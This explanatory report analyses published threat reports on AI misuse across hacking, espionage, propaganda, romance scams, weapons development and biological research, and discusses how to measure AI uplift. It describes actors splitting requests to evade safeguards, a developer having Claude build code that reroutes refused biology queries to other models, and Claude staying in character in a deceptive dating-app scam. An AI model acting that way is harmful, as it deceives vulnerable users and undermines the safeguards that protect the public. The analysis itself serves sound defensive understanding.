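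A cyber assessment would count 14 successful break-ins but would probably miss much of the danger to an ordinary party supporter, which comes from the search engine and from data that the hacktivist did not have to steal from a party. Building the search engine meant importing files, matching phone and identity numbers, and ranking results. This is ordinary software engineering, which a test of hacking skill does not measure. Anthropic attributes the whole platform to one person but does not report how many people used it or whether anyone on it came to harm.

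### Russian espionage at every stage

GTG-20006 had far greater ambitions. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting that ties this actor to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. It pursued more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, among them ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and defence companies. Anthropic found AI at every stage:

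- Choosing targets. AI examined email and remote-access systems, searched public sources and drew up lists of people to deceive.
- Getting in. AI set up the deceptive messages and the servers behind them. It also carried out parts of the intrusions directly, running commands on victims' systems, collecting passwords and moving through their networks.
- Collecting. AI extracted and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.
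- Staying in. AI helped the group to keep its access to accounts. When a security product recognised one of the group's programs, AI agents rebuilt it.

People made each targeting decision and otherwise intervened mainly to refine the written instructions for the automated work. Some scheduled jobs, such as copying files from victims' cloud storage, ran without human involvement.

The group is known to have copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stolen a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, which it then spent several days reverse-engineering. It also obtained mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

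The group broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels. It combined guest information from the hotels' systems with data from guests' devices to choose its next targets, and was particularly interested in people connected to Ukraine. Microsoft's researchers had described the same method of theft in July 2026. The group also gained access to victims' live camera streams and copied private conversations from WhatsApp accounts. Its WhatsApp targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. An assessor who counted surveillance only as the campaign's final harm would miss that it also helped the group find new victims.

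A hacktivist and a state espionage group used similar methods in their campaigns. Anthropic concludes that such actors now differ more in intent than in sophistication. It also warns against equating automation with severity, because a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins it investigated.

### Propaganda, personnel and forged documents in the Central African Republic

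In the operation that Anthropic calls GTG-04001, a Russian-speaking actor in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to supply a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, with material that favoured Russia and attacked France and the local opposition. The operation did not require hacking. An investigation by the project All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017.

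The actor chose each topic, supplied the talking points, and seems to have done most of the planning before using Claude. Claude turned the points into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts. Some were for the president's spokesperson and for the director of the Russian House, a cultural centre that Russia uses for political influence. The actor wanted the finished material to sound like a Central African journalist's work.

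The actor also used Claude to manage the newsroom's staff. Claude drafted employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". It also wrote job descriptions, a scoring scheme for articles and a three-strikes dismissal process. The actor then scored the staff's articles and asked Claude which employees to keep and which to fire. This work helped keep the newsroom producing the same message every day, but it reached no listener directly, and a test of how persuasive a model's propaganda is would not cover it.

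The operation also tracked opposition politicians, regularly updating its data on them, and forged letters from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. Anthropic does not specify how much of the tracking or forgery Claude did. Claude refused one request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The actor instead used claims from anonymous sources. If Claude had agreed, the propaganda could have led directly to arrests or violence.

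The station broadcast the content daily on FM radio, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it further. Anthropic does not know how many listeners changed their minds, but the operation reached a real audience, unlike most of the influence operations in the same report. For example, a French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 invented news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. It had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them, but drew very little response. The agency produced far more text than anyone could have written by hand in that time, but it had no established outlet, whereas the actor in Bangui had a radio station that had been broadcasting for years.

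### Dating apps and romance scams

A Chinese app studio, GTG-15001, used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to pose as most of the people on them. The apps advertised their service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, and over 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people.

Users paid to keep talking. Messages and matches used up an allowance, and users had to buy coins to refill it. The studio divided the work that kept them paying among several AI models and a paid workforce:

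- Claude ran the conversations, with instructions never to disclose that the personas were automated.
- A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the human workers, scored the attractiveness of faces and checked photographs and voices.
- An image-editing model made the personas' pictures.
- Real people, about one for every three AI personas, made live video calls and followed users on social media.

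The human workers persuaded doubtful users that the app was genuine. They too had AI help, as the smaller model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The software also faked likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

No single conversation revealed the scheme. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service and did not mention payments or deception. In a few sampled exchanges, some with users who disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude noted the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character in its replies. The operation involved only one domain, fraud, but no company could see all of it from its own model's activity. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies. It gives no figure for the users' losses.

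OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, "Date Bait", in which both AI and human scammers messaged victims. The scam very likely originated in Cambodia, and it targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI divides such scams into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs emotion and a "sting" that takes the money. For the ping, the scammers used ChatGPT to write social media advertisements for a fake dating service, and an AI chatbot posed as its flirtatious receptionist. For the zing, victims moved to Telegram, where they received a mix of automated messages and messages from human scammers. A "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pushed each victim through a series of "tasks", each requiring a larger payment than the last. For the sting, the scammers demanded a final, even larger payment for invented fees.

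ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and drafted daily reports on each victim, including the amount the scammers hoped to extract at the end. OpenAI thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest that they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI considers the paid, targeted advertisements a key reason that victims responded. Access to an audience mattered at least as much as the quality of the text, as it did with the Bangui radio station.

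Another Cambodian network, in the border town of Poipet, combined investment, romance and gambling frauds. It used ChatGPT to create false identities, translate messages and draft internal notices, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026). The network also posed as the police, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Total losses are unknown, though some of the scammers mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars. The accounts also produced recruitment images and material about human trafficking and forced crime. The people who typed the messages may therefore have been harmed too, and an estimate of victims' financial losses would not include that harm.

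### The false American patriot

Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian speaker, working alone, who ran a Telegram channel for American supporters of Donald Trump and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, and used it to find victims for cryptocurrency fraud. He used political posts much as the investment fraud in the invented example uses false news.

He opened the channel in February 2021 and ran it without AI for more than four years, first forwarding other people's posts and then sharing links to news. In September 2025 he began adding AI-generated images, and he later moved to posts written entirely by AI. The channel had about 17,000 subscribers when Trend Micro examined it. Trend Micro lists these subscribers among the results of his use of Google's Gemini model, but an unknown number had joined before he used any AI.

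Gemini rewrote news stories in QAnon's cryptic style. It also set up servers, repaired faulty code, tested stolen access keys and suggested likely passwords for website administrators. Venice.ai, another AI service, ran a chatbot that posed as a terminal of the secret financial system that many QAnon followers believe in. The man chose the audience and bought stolen login data. He usually approved posts before they appeared, but he could let the system publish by itself.

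That automation went wrong at least once. After a 16-hour session with Gemini, he left the new posting system running, apparently while he slept. It posted every 20 minutes through the night, and Russian slang appeared in the supposed American's messages. When he came back, he had Gemini correct both faults. A subscriber who noticed them before he did would have had good reason to doubt everything the channel posted afterwards, including its financial advice.

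In September 2025 the man offered subscribers a program he described as a cryptocurrency wallet. It gave him remote control of their computers and the keys to any existing wallet they imported. He also promoted a digital token, and asked Gemini how much he could earn by driving up a price and selling once his chatbot had 5,000 active users. He emptied at least one victim's wallet, but the token brought no meaningful returns, and the chatbot was not working when Trend Micro looked at it.

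Separately, he cracked 29 administrator accounts on the websites of weapons retailers, law offices, medical practices and other small businesses, and he got into at least one company. Trend Micro does not report that he used these accounts in the cryptocurrency scheme, so the break-ins may have been part of a second campaign. The link between the channel and the fraud is much clearer. In his notes he called subscribers "mammoths", Russian slang for easy victims. Trend Micro searched the channel's archive for terms such as "Putin" and "Ukraine" and found no messages arguing for Russian interests, so an influence team looking for state propaganda might have dismissed the channel, and a fraud team might have had no reason to read political posts.

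### Paperwork for Chinese "cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The user's six-part plan included negative comments online, complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and an effort to stir up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign went ahead without it. At the end of the month the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that described five of the six parts as already under way.

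OpenAI therefore saw mostly paperwork, which described a very large operation. According to one report, there were 300 operators in a single province, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams used AI to monitor and profile people, translate and write, mainly using models that ran on their own computers, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

Much of the pressure on critics did not require AI. According to the user, officers arrested and questioned a young woman over a post that favoured Taiwan. They put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and spread the pictures online as if they were authentic. Operators hacked dissidents' livestreams, and some posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident living abroad. They also forged documents from an American county court to try to get a social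 media company to remove an account, but did not complete the attempt. The operation combined propaganda, surveillance, hacking and intimidation under one authority and had a large human staff.

The campaign against Takaichi failed to attract a large audience. Its most-watched video on one YouTube channel had four views in late November, and its most popular meme on an art-sharing site had 108. By the user's count, platforms removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Across all its targets, the user's unit reported making more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

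However, audience size is a poor measure of harassment, because a threat to a dissident's family can work even if only one person sees it. According to the user's reports, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely. OpenAI could not prove or disprove many of these claims, but it found public traces that matched others, including a rare hashtag and a false announcement that a living dissident had died. Savov reports in *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations* that Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, said she saw no basis for the accusation.

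A smaller operation with a similar mix of activities came to light a few months later. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably in China, that produced comments and cartoons against American tariffs, created material to harass dissidents and edited work reports. One user also asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor the social media posts of "key persons". ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing data but did not suggest ways to collect it. Most of the posts that OpenAI found received little or no response.

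### Other ways of joining the stages

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it, combined hacking with fraud. Anthropic tracks these affiliates as GTG-50014. In one attack on a software provider, AI agents did nearly all the work and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. In another case, the criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. One affiliate also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards, which they kept developing with AI. Across the hacking cases in its report, Anthropic found that people stayed heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them.

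In GTG-14010, surveillance led to an attempt to recruit informants. An actor aligned with the Chinese government collected messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups with separate systems, then used Claude to organise the material and profile people near Uyghur armed units in Syria who might be open to an approach because of money trouble, disillusionment or separation from their families. The actor spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote the approaches in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived and played an expert who checked each message for mistakes. Anthropic reports offers of payment but not whether anyone accepted. Claude refused several requests, including one for help with covert interrogation.

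GTG-84006, an operation that Anthropic links to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK, combined propaganda with surveillance. It gathered material from over 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. The operation used Claude to read about 8,400 posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operation then analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. Propaganda and deception thus supplied new material for surveillance. People controlled approvals through a committee and a formal content review.

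A Turkish technology company sold a similar operation as a product. Its platform for Malaysia, GTG-84005, profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies using census and electoral data. It also ran about 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site, and it included fabricated dossiers on an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude helped build most of this, although it refused some requests. Anthropic found no evidence that the content reached genuine communities beyond the platform's own accounts.

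Two Russian operations built false research institutes. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes AI-written posts that promoted a self-described institute in Israel, whose website contained copied academic work. The campaign had a small audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the later operation "Dark Clark". *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that real researchers in Latin America worked for its "Social Research Center" without knowing that Russians ran it, and that much of what the centre published appeared to be their own honest research.

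The operators of Dark Clark used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and also to make fake leaked documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation's reach higher than that of any it had disrupted before, even though AI wrote little of the published content.

### The cases compared

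In the table, "AI" means AI did at least part of the work at a stage, including building the software for it. "People" means the stage took place but the source reports no AI use there, and "unclear" means the source does not establish whether AI was used. A dash means the source does not report the stage.

| Case | Profiling people | Breaking into systems | Publishing propaganda | Deceiving individuals | Taking money | Staff records and reports |
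|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hacktivist | AI | AI | – | – | – | – |
| Russian espionage | AI | AI | – | AI | – | – |
| Central African Republic | Unclear | – | AI | – | – | AI |
| Dating apps | – | – | – | AI | AI | – |
| "Date Bait" scam | People | – | – | AI | AI | AI |
| False American patriot | – | AI | AI | AI | Unclear | – |
| Chinese "special operations" | AI | People | AI | People | – | AI |
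| ShinyHunters affiliates | – | AI | – | Unclear | AI | – |
| Recruitment in Syria | AI | – | Planned | AI | – | AI |
| Iranian opposition group | AI | – | AI | AI | – | – |
| Malaysian election platform | AI | – | AI | – | – | – |
| "Dark Clark" | – | – | AI | People | – | AI |

Profiling often occurs together with propaganda or the deception of individuals, which makes sense because operators can use a profile to decide whom to approach and what to say. In five of the twelve cases, across propaganda, fraud and espionage, operators also used AI to handle staff records or internal reports. No attack stage in the Lockheed Martin or MITRE schemes covers that kind of office work.

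At least four of the twelve operations used more than one AI model: those of the lone hacktivist, the dating-app studio, the false patriot and the Chinese teams.

In the twelve cases, no actor stole documents and then had AI write propaganda based on them, although every part of such a campaign appears somewhere in the table. The hacktivist came closest but published a search engine instead of articles. No one used AI both to search hacked private messages for promising fraud victims and to converse with those victims. The false patriot's operation is the only one in which AI helped with both hacking and propaganda. Its propaganda supplied victims for fraud but used nothing from the hacked websites.

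## Reported weapons programmes, from research to procurement

None of those twelve operations set out to build a weapon. Weapons work is harder for an AI company to observe, because much of it takes place in workshops, laboratories and test ranges. A programme starts with research and design. Engineers then write software, obtain materials, and build and test a prototype. The last stage is using the weapon. Other people support this work by gathering intelligence on rival weapons and possible targets, and by buying parts. All of this can belong to one campaign, even if the people buying parts never meet the engineers.

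Biological weapons need their own list of stages. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses six: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), tests show that AI helps more with some stages than with others.

### A failed rocket test in Yemen

A cell in northern Yemen, GTG-87001, ran three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. Anthropic does not name the cell's sponsor. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) notes that the Iran-backed Houthi rebels control the area. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, concludes from the context that the Houthis were behind the work.

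The cell used Claude in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies at once, assigning one to write guidance code, another to do research and a third to review the code. They hid what the software was for and split the work across many sessions. Safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the members asked Claude to help them find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

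Claude therefore helped both before and after a physical stage it could not carry out. How much it added is unclear. The cell already had the hardware and people who understood it. Without Claude, the cell might have hired a programmer, taken a year longer or given up. These possibilities imply very different amounts of uplift. The failed flight doesn't settle this, since a rocket can fail for reasons unrelated to its software. The cell had also built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so banning the cell's accounts did not remove everything it had gained.

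The other three development cases did not reach a field test. A small Russian team, probably freelancers, wrote software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, but eight of those accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work.

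In China, one actor built about 16 software modules for planning attacks on air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another used Claude largely for documents, including a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Claude played a hostile reviewer after each draft, and the actor used the criticism to improve the next one. The actor also wrote a specification meant to win a manufacturer's approval, which the work needed before it could move on to certification and testing. Failing to get approval can delay a weapons programme as much as an engineering problem can, but tests of engineering skill do not cover the work of getting it.

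### Purchasing and intelligence gathering

The Russian procurement operation GTG-27006 centred on a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The goods it sought included magnetic sensors, solar wafers, oxygen systems for aircrew and encryption systems. Claude looked for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, and drafted requests for quotes in three languages, concealing the final customer. It also used browser agents to gather prices for roughly 40 items per tender and merged the spreadsheets, work that would otherwise have taken a clerk's time.

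Anthropic found the operation hard to identify because each request seemed "individually mundane". The clearest evidence of intent came from briefings to a director, in which the manager openly described the aim of evading European trade controls. Some of the orders may not have been military. The manager claimed that the sensors were for civilian medical work, and Anthropic could not confirm the identity of every final customer. Anthropic does not report whether any of the goods ended up in a weapon.

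If a weapons programme cannot legally buy a part it needs, purchasing may be its bottleneck, and a model that finds a willing supplier may help more than one that improves the design. Yet a test of dangerous abilities is unlikely to include a task as ordinary as writing a request for a quote.

In another supporting operation, a self-described defence intelligence writer in China used Claude to study foreign microwave weapons and trace their suppliers. The writer led a team of three, whose work included a 23-page report for senior leaders.

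The user of the Iranian account GTG-30005 had Claude compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces in the region, using public information on ships' movements and the names of personnel in photograph captions. Through the same account, the user also designed parts of a domestic surveillance platform that linked number-plate recognition to mobile phone identification, and separately analysed the membership of a private Telegram group. Anthropic treats the naval research and the surveillance software as separate activities. The shared account does not show that they belonged to one campaign, because a contractor can serve two government clients with unrelated goals. They would count as compound misuse only with evidence that the surveillance helped the targeting or that both served the same plan.

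### Grading how far a programme got

Anthropic used NASA's Technology Readiness Levels to rate the maturity of the systems that the Russian drone team was attempting to build. NASA devised the scale to describe how close an unfinished system is to working. It runs from 1, where researchers have observed only basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has worked in actual use. At level 4 a component works in the laboratory, and at level 6 a prototype works in a realistic setting.

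Anthropic also placed the team's work on a "systems engineering V". The left arm descends from requirements to detailed design, the bottom stands for building the parts or writing the code, and the right arm climbs through integration and testing to a check against the original requirements. Anthropic drew another V for the Yemeni cell. It used the military's joint targeting cycle for the air-defence software. For the microwave study, it used the intelligence cycle, which runs from tasking and collection to distributing the results. These diagrams suit their cases, but they offer no way to rank the programmes against each other.

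A readiness level describes the system, not AI's contribution to it. If a team reaches level 5 with Claude, the uplift depends on whether it would have reached level 5, 4 or 2 by the same date without Claude. Subtracting one level from the other to measure uplift would also be misleading, because the steps are not equal. Moving from a laboratory bench to a realistic trial may take far more work than all the earlier steps together.

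Rating components separately can also make a programme look more advanced than it is. A drone with mature guidance software but no working airframe cannot fly, and the makers of a proven prototype may still be unable to buy parts for a thousand more or train people to use them. Finally, the ratings depend on what the assessor can see. Anthropic acknowledges that it had limited visibility into the Yemeni programme as a whole, and that its diagram covers the cell's use of Claude for guidance software. The cell may have made much more or much less progress on other parts of the programme.

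### Five cases of biological research

The biology cases are harder to interpret, because nobody has established that any of them was part of a weapons programme. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists, does not assert that they intended harm, and withholds their names, institutions and countries. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz about one case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised".

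Outside experts who read the report before publication used stronger language. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. The published evidence shows that people who hid their use of Claude did research that could contribute to a weapon, and that some of this research had links to states or a military institute. It does not show that these people were state-sponsored weapons developers.

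The amount of help varied greatly, and the number of messages was a poor guide to it. In one case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers, which automatically detect and block dangerous content, kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models. Anthropic judged the help from the weaker ones to be "primarily clerical assistance" in data analysis and in planning studies. In another case, a reseller's customer had the much stronger Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The laboratory work would still have to follow.

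In a case involving the chikungunya virus, the classifier blocked every exchange about a grant application for research at a military institute. The application had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model, and regained access to Claude within days of a ban. Claude later wrote much of the code for diverting biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also edited material from the virus research, which had continued. An assessment of Claude's answers to biology questions would have shown a successful block, but not the use of other models or Claude's help with the software.

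The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher catalogued venom molecules and built software to optimise them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. The classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons with catastrophic potential, not specialists working on new compounds (company thresholds for biology raise a similar problem).

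Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five published cases are therefore a selection of the most worrying, and give little indication of how common such research is.

### Why one request reveals so little

Biology is *dual use*, meaning that the same knowledge can serve a vaccine or a weapon. A single request is then nearly useless as evidence of intent, for a reason that Bayes' rule makes precise. Write $W$ for a weapons programme, $C$ for civilian research and $r$ for the request:

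$$\frac{P(W \mid r)}{P(C \mid r)} = \frac{P(r \mid W)}{P(r \mid C)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(C)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one weapons researcher for every 1,000 civilian ones. If both are equally likely to ask for help with a particular analysis, the middle fraction is 1, and after reading the request an assessor should still put the odds at 1 to 1,000. The request is no evidence of who is asking, even if the help would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands.

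Context can change the odds that a researcher is working on weapons. If weapons researchers are 20 times as likely as civilian ones to work at a military institute, learning of such an affiliation raises the odds to 1 in 50. If weapons researchers are also five times as likely to disguise what they are studying, finding a disguise as well raises the odds to 1 in 10, provided the two signs are independent. That could well justify an investigation, though the researcher would still probably be a civilian.

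All five biology cases involved getting round the company's regional restrictions, but this is weak evidence of harmful intent, because an honest scientist in a blocked country has the same reason to do it. Intent is even harder to judge when researchers don't know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed that their work was basic or defensive science. Even reading all of such a researcher's messages might reveal no harmful intent.

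For these reasons Anthropic argues that classifiers alone cannot allow the benefits of advanced biology while preventing the harm, and favours giving access to users whose identity and institution it can verify. For the same reasons, an assessor measuring what AI adds to a weapons programme has to group requests by project and institution before judging them.

### Tests of targeting and weapons engineering

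Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested what models can do at these stages. The tests covered parts of the military kill chain, which begins with finding a target and fixing its location.

One test of "finding" used 200 tasks built from invented social media posts about two fictional protest movements. Models had to work out which accounts on different platforms belonged to the same person, and which people would interest an investigator. Claude Mythos Preview did best. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours just to read. The model finished in about 11 minutes. The invented posts were repetitive and unnatural, so the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting success against real people.

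In the first test of "fixing" a person's location, models had to work out where 6,000 real photographs were taken without searching the web. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km. Top-division players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street-level images, had a median error of 151 km, although they saw different images and could look around the scene. In a second test, models read a week of old Twitter posts from each of 1,697 users and could search the web. At least one model reliably placed 135 of these users, or 8%, within a kilometre of their presumed home. Most of the 135 had named a street, a venue or a campus building, and Anthropic considers 23 of the results mostly lucky guesses.

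The weapons tests took place entirely in simulation. A model wrote flight software for a small drone, received the results of each test flight and revised its code. In the steering task it had 12 launches per trial to hit a vehicle. The table gives the median location errors and the share of launches that hit:

| Model | Error from photographs | Error from posts | Hits on a parked, brightly coloured car | Hits across all nine settings |
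|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20 km | 70% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 21 km | 53% | 10% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 22 km | 80% | 20% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31 km | 5% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 26 km | 15% | 1.6% |

Even the best models did much worse in harder conditions. Opus 5 hit a car moving at a steady speed in 47% of launches, but a drab one in only 8%, and no model consistently hit camouflaged or evading vehicles. In a load-dropping task, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 landed almost every drop within five metres of a stationary target. With a weaving target and gusting wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights and every other model on 7% or fewer. When the simulation cut off satellite navigation, Opus 5 came within five metres of its destination on about a third of flights. No model succeeded at the hardest navigation setting, in which the drone received false signals.

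Which model is better depends on the task. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 5 at locating photographs, but Opus 5 was better at steering. An actor with access to both could use each where it is stronger. Kimi K3 matters for a different reason, which is that anyone can download it and no company can ban a person from using a copy on their own computer.

Multiplying these scores would not give the chance that a whole operation succeeds. The navigation task counts a drone as arrived only if it gets within five metres, while the steering task starts hundreds of metres from the target. A flight that failed the navigation test could still have come close enough to start the steering task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a related problem with chemical and biological tests. They mostly assess individual tools, so it is unclear whether they overestimate or underestimate the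 risk.

Anthropic considers its weapons results a lower bound on what the models can do, because they worked without the internet, ready-made solutions or a human partner. This is reasonable for the simulator but less certain for real hardware, since the simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones. The tests also had no comparison group of human engineers working without AI, so they cannot show uplift. Anthropic says it did not measure uplift directly and expects shortages of materials to keep holding many actors back.

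### Do physical stages limit what AI can add?

Sceptics emphasise those shortages. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records the view that building a biological weapon takes real-world expertise that AI cannot supply, and that even capable actors avoid such weapons because it is hard to protect oneself from them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues similarly from the history of terrorism. Groups have needed resources, organisation and the ability to carry out a plan, and not knowing how to build a weapon has rarely been their only obstacle. Some groups also depend on local people who would turn against them after a massacre.

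The opposing argument is that the physical stages also involve a lot of information work, such as finding suppliers, planning and diagnosing failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 experts had expected AI to match top virology teams at troubleshooting only after 2030, but tests found that it already had. It accepts, however, that making a pathogen still requires laboratory skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet. It describes the evidence from laboratory work, including a controlled trial with novices, as mixed. It also cites an analysis arguing that others have overstated the barrier posed by *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a task and find hard to write down, though researchers disagree about this.

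Troubleshooting matters most to a group that can try again. Suppose that each attempt to build a device has a 10% chance of working. A group with materials for five independent attempts has a 41% chance ($1 - 0.9^5$) of at least one success if it has time for all five. If diagnosing each failure takes so long that the group manages only two attempts, its chance is 19%. AI that speeds up diagnosis enough to allow all five could more than double the group's chance without handling any equipment. A group with materials for only one attempt would gain nothing from faster diagnosis.

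The sceptical argument is therefore strongest for a novice with no laboratory, supplier or colleagues. It is much weaker for the actors in Anthropic's weapons cases, who already had hardware and expertise, and for the bird flu researcher, whose group probably had physical access to virus samples. Software, analysis and purchasing may have been the slower stages for them. But such actors can also do the most without AI, because a state programme can hire engineers and scientists. AI may save such a programme a lot of labour while changing its chance of success only a little.

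### Weapons work combined with propaganda or fraud

No public case combines work on mass-casualty weapons with propaganda or with fraud against the public. The combination appears only in risk models, such as the six-stage biological chain, in which "amplification" means using deception to increase the effect of an attack.

The deception in the real cases was more limited. The Moscow buyer misled suppliers about the final customer, and several of the biology users hid their identities and locations to gain access to Claude. Neither was meant to sway public opinion or raise money for a weapon.

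The absence of a combined case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons before September 2026, and Anthropic's sample has five cases. Propaganda meant to magnify an attack would also probably come late in a campaign, and none of the five cases is known to have gone beyond research.

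## What threat reports can and cannot show about uplift

A threat report can prove that a use of AI is possible, because somebody has already done it. It can often also show which stages of a campaign involved AI. OpenAI found comments from ChatGPT posted word for word on X and Telegram, and Anthropic matched Claude's text exactly to a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet. The people behind a campaign are harder to identify, so Anthropic grades its confidence. It links an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence, but has only low confidence that the actor who tried to recruit informants in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security.

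To measure uplift, an assessor needs a baseline for performance without AI, a count of similar attempts that failed or escaped notice, and a figure for the harm to victims. Threat reports rarely contain this information.

### Campaigns without a comparison

A few cases come close to having a baseline. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups. The unit once had many teams of analysts but is now a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. This before-and-after comparison is better than most, but Anthropic does not report how many investigations the larger unit produced or whether they were more thorough.

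Refusals sometimes also provide evidence about uplift. After ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the operators went ahead anyway, so they did not need ChatGPT's help with the planning. But they had other AI models, and nobody knows what they would have managed without any AI.

The lone hacktivist got into 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked, or a third. Nobody has a success rate for a similar hacktivist working without AI, so this rate can't show how many of the 14 break-ins AI made possible.

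Finding AI among an actor's tools does not prove that it contributed to the crime. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, examined an operation that secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, with as many as 582 connected at once. The actor used AI to maintain servers, but nothing in the conversations Talos recovered linked AI to the mining software. An assessor who counted this as an AI-enabled mining campaign might be crediting AI with work it did not do.

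### How cases reach publication

Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. It also can publish only the misuse it detects. Detection and selection can skew the published cases in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 groups misuse a model and 100 of them are skilled. If the company detects 20% of the unskilled groups and 2% of the skilled ones, it finds 180 unskilled groups and 2 skilled ones. Skilled groups are then 10% of all the groups but about 1% of those detected. If the company publishes the ten most striking cases, including both skilled groups, their share rises to 20%. A reader who sees only those ten cases cannot infer that the true share is 10%.

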